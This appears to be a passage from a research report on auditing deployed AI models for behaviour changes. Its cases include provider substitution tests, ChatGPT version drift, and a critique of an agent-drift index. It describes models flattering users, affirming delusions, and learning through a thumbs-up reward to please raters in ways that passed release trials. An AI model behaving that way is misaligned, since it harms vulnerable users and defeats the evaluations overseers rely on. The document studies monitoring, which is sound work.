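Investigators could adapt a technique from *DriftGuard* to find out where a change enters a run. The technique restores an agent's state just before an action, changes one stored memory, and continues both the original and the altered run with the same random seed. Replacing the model instead of the memory would show whether two model versions act differently in the same situation, and whether the difference affects what the firm pays.

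A pilot could start with the agent logs and violation-finding code that Saebo and colleagues have published. An investigator could remove the comments that exert pressure, run the general tests on what the agents wrote, and compare the alarms with the known violations. With ten runs per condition, the tests would detect only the largest changes.

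## Evidence from deployed systems

Auditors who test a commercial AI service can often tell that its behavior differs from a reference, but they rarely learn why. The provider may have changed the model, the instructions it adds to each request, or the surrounding software, and nobody outside the company can check which.

### Audits of commercial endpoints

An *endpoint* is an address through which customers' software can use a particular model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run them for comparison. Each test had a 1% false alarm rate, and an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit version in at least half of ten tests. An endpoint that served either version faithfully would almost never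 fail, but 11 of the 31 did, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four.

The number of endpoints that failed depended on the prompts. Eight of the 11 failed when asked to continue Wikipedia passages, and the other three failed only on programming problems or general instructions. The researchers ran the longer programming and instruction tests only on the two smaller models, so they may have missed deviations in the larger ones.

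Some of the deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. The published samples suggest that the answers from Perplexity's version were less varied. When asked to continue a book reference, it named the same publisher and year in all three samples shown. Although the researchers had requested the standard sampling temperature, a lower one could have this effect without any change to the weights, so the deviation doesn't show that Perplexity had substituted another model.

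Two years later, Wang and colleagues looked for hidden instructions on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. They compared the number of tokens each provider reported for a prompt with the number that the model's official chat template (its standard conversation format) should produce. The counts differed at 44% of the 75 endpoints, but only nine endpoints consistently reported extra tokens, and one more did so on some calls. The rest of the 44% includes endpoints that used shorter templates or whose counts varied from call to call. For five of the nine, the excess was a single token, which is too short to be an instruction and may be only a formatting mark.

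The researchers then ran three tests on nine endpoints. AgentProv, which compares tool choices, accepted seven endpoints as the advertised model. The other two tests use the text of the answers. The rank-based test accepted two endpoints, and Model Equality Testing accepted one.

| Endpoint | Extra tokens | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
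| Gemma-3n-E4B | 7 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Qwen3-8B | none | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Gemma-3-4B | none | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Mistral-Nemo | none | rejects | rejects | rejects |

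Some of these results are compatible because the tests check different things. If a provider adds a sentence to every prompt but serves the advertised weights, Model Equality Testing can correctly report that the answers have changed while AgentProv correctly reports that the model hasn't.

However, the results don't show whether this happened. Both text-based tests rejected the Qwen3-14B endpoint, while AgentProv accepted it. Wang and colleagues got the same combination in controlled experiments when they added a one-sentence prompt to one Qwen model, and again when they stored another Qwen model's weights in 4 bits. It might also appear if a provider sent some requests to a cheaper model, since AgentProv can miss a substitution that affects half the requests.

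The token counts do little to settle whether hidden prompts caused the rejections. Model Equality Testing rejected all five endpoints with extra tokens, as expected if hidden prompts were the cause, but it also rejected three of the four without extra tokens. If extra tokens were unrelated to rejection, the one endpoint that wasn't rejected would still be among those four 44% of the time. Token counts also can't reveal quantized weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without knowing the true serving setup, their explanations are only correlational.

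AgentProv also compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own service and found no difference in any of them. We would expect this if OpenRouter simply forwards the requests, though outsiders cannot confirm that it does. Providers could in principle supply a cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer, but Gao and colleagues note that this requires the providers' cooperation and that one such method took 41 minutes per prediction for a small image classifier.

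### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

If a provider keeps an old version of a model available, testers can put identical questions to the old and new versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way and found both large improvements and large declines. By one measure GPT-4 became safer, since it directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. But the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

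The researchers also measured some of the noise by running the same version twice. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June. Kaplan calls these reruns the closest published counterpart to testing an unchanged model against itself, but points out that neither this study nor similar ones report the smallest change they could detect.

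*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an AI as Normal Technology essay responding to the first version of the paper, criticized the finding that fewer programs worked, because the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. In June, GPT-4 usually surrounded its code with formatting marks that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested the programs again. The success rate now rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. They still consider the formatting a problem, because the prompt had asked for the code only.

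Whether this change is relevant to the model's goal depends on what the goal includes. The update would break the product of a company whose software runs the code automatically, but it would give better code to a programmer who copies it from the chat window. A distribution-shift test would flag the change in both cases.

A similar argument arose over prime numbers. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues tested the models only on primes, and GPT-4's accuracy collapsed. The essay's test on composite numbers showed that GPT-4 had nearly always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, which suggested that neither version could tell primes from composites. But when Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%.

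The likely explanation is that the two groups chose different composite numbers. AI as Normal Technology used products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognize. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which about 95% of composite numbers have a factor below 30, and many are even. The March version could probably recognize these easy cases, an ability the June version did not show, since it called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. The essay's numbers were too hard to reveal this difference.

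One of the tasks tested an agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions. Its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the example shown, the March version found the right answer but didn't write it in the format the program required, so the user received an error message. An auditor who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the agent had become far better at research.

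James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Providers can also update a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* examines how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusion or believe in conspiracies. A second language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders recorded negative behaviors, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In mid-August 2025, the model available to programmers as "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name.

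The August conversations came from an earlier benchmark called SpiralBench, so differences between the test procedures might explain part of the change. But a general difference in procedure would probably have affected both models, and ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both rounds. GPT-5 also graded all of these conversations. The comparison uses only 14 scenarios, though a reversal this large is unlikely to be chance. Unlike a test on wording, the comparison measures behavior that matters. It can't show whether OpenAI had changed the model's weights, its instructions or something else.

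The study also compared the API with the chat window that most people use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat window. OpenAI's documentation presents the two as the same model. An auditor who tests the model through the API may therefore be measuring behavior that ordinary users never see.

In the chat window, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. ChatGPT-4o did so mostly early in the conversation, while ChatGPT-5 did so more and more as it went on. A test that compares per-conversation averages would miss this difference, which matters to a user whose delusion is getting worse.

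### A sycophantic update

Companies sometimes publish the cause of a change in a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

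Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped cause the problem. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in them because of the fault they needed to detect.

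Of the deployed changes described here, this update comes closest to a change in goals, because training had changed what the model was rewarded for. A general test on the text of the model's answers would almost certainly have flagged it. But OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the test would probably have flagged the others too. The expert testers also noticed a change, but some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery.

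### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why many users of its coding agent complained of worse results in March and April 2026. The company found three causes, none of which involved a change to the model's weights.

| Change | In effect | Why tests missed it or underestimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Internal tests showed only slightly worse results |
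| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | The tests used before release showed no decline |

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its staff did not reproduce the problems when they used the product themselves. One reason, according to InfoQ (2026), is that staff were using different builds from the public.

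The bug is a real example of the same problem as the purchasing agent that favors a supplier only on parts above $10,000. Fixed probes that run without an hour's pause will never trigger it. The live logs contained affected sessions, but to find the bug, a tester would have had to think of comparing sessions before and after a long break.

The instruction to write less limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. A test of text length would have detected the change immediately, but it would have shown only that the instruction worked as intended. The harm was a 3% drop on one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later. If this means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the drop 80% of the time would take about 2,900 runs before the change and as many after. A single run of a benchmark before and after the change could easily miss it, since the scores of Bjarnason and colleagues'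 unchanged coding agents varied by similar amounts from run to run.

Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, independently analyzed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it toward editing first. InfoQ reports that the symptoms she described closely match Anthropic's account, though the account does not confirm all of her claims.

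Of these cases, her analysis comes closest to a distribution-shift test on real agent trajectories. She also chose her feature well, because an agent that edits code it hasn't read is more likely to break it. But we can't use live logs to distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the work it was given. And with about 34 tool calls per session, there are far fewer independent observations than 234,760.

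### Goblins

Changes that look harmless can also reveal a fault in training. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and other mythical creatures unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%. This happened because a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally favored metaphors about such creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

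Counting one word was enough to show the change, and comparing personalities helped locate its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the "Nerdy" personality in March and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The word became more common again in GPT-5.5, even though that model never had the personality.

A harmless shift can be worth investigating when nobody can explain it, because the same training may also have changed behavior that matters. An auditor would normally dismiss mentions of goblins as a change of style, but their cause resembles that of the sycophantic update. In both cases, a reward favored something its designers had not intended.

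### An index tested only on simulated agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes monitoring deployed agents with a single number, the Agent Stability Index, which is a weighted average of 12 scores. These include the similarity of outputs (measured with embeddings), the choice and order of tools, the length of answers and how often people have to intervene. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index is computed over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

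The paper reports that drift cuts agents' success rate from 87.3% to 50.6%. But all 847 workflows behind these figures are simulated, and so are the labels for correct answers. The results follow from assumptions about how agents degrade, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how much harm drift does. The very small p-values don't make the results stronger evidence about real agents, because anyone can make a p-value smaller by simulating more runs. Some of the reported harm is also built into the comparison. For example, drifting systems needed more human intervention, but the rate of intervention is one of the 12 scores that determine whether a system counts as drifting.

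The formula can be checked without logs. Rath calls human intervention the ultimate indicator of drift, yet it has a weight of only one-fifteenth. If that score fell from 1 to 0, an index of 0.94 (the starting value in the simulated control group) would fall only to about 0.87, far above the alarm threshold. If an agent instead switched to equivalent tools with different names, and its three tool-use scores each fell by 0.8, the index would drop to 0.74 and set off an alarm, although the agent would be doing the same work.

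### Better evidence from real updates

Deployed systems provide real user requests and real company updates, which laboratory experiments lack. Their main weakness as evidence is that they have no control group, but companies could often create one. Anthropic now promises to introduce risky changes to Claude Code gradually. If it chose at random which users received a change first, the old and new versions would get the same mix of requests during the same weeks. Changes in the agent's circumstances would then cancel out, as they do with fixed probes, and no one would have to invent the tasks. OpenAI's user trials already compare versions in real use, but they have measured the wrong thing.

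Past incidents could also provide cases with known answers for checking these tests. Anthropic ran a controlled experiment on a real update when it removed lines from its instructions to measure the effect of each. A company that kept trajectories from before, during and after such an incident could let researchers run kernel, classifier and embedding tests on them and compare the alarms with those from harmless updates.

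Such a collection would include only faults that somebody eventually noticed. It could show how much sooner a test would have caught the sycophantic update or the bug in Claude Code, but not how many harmful changes both users and tests have missed.
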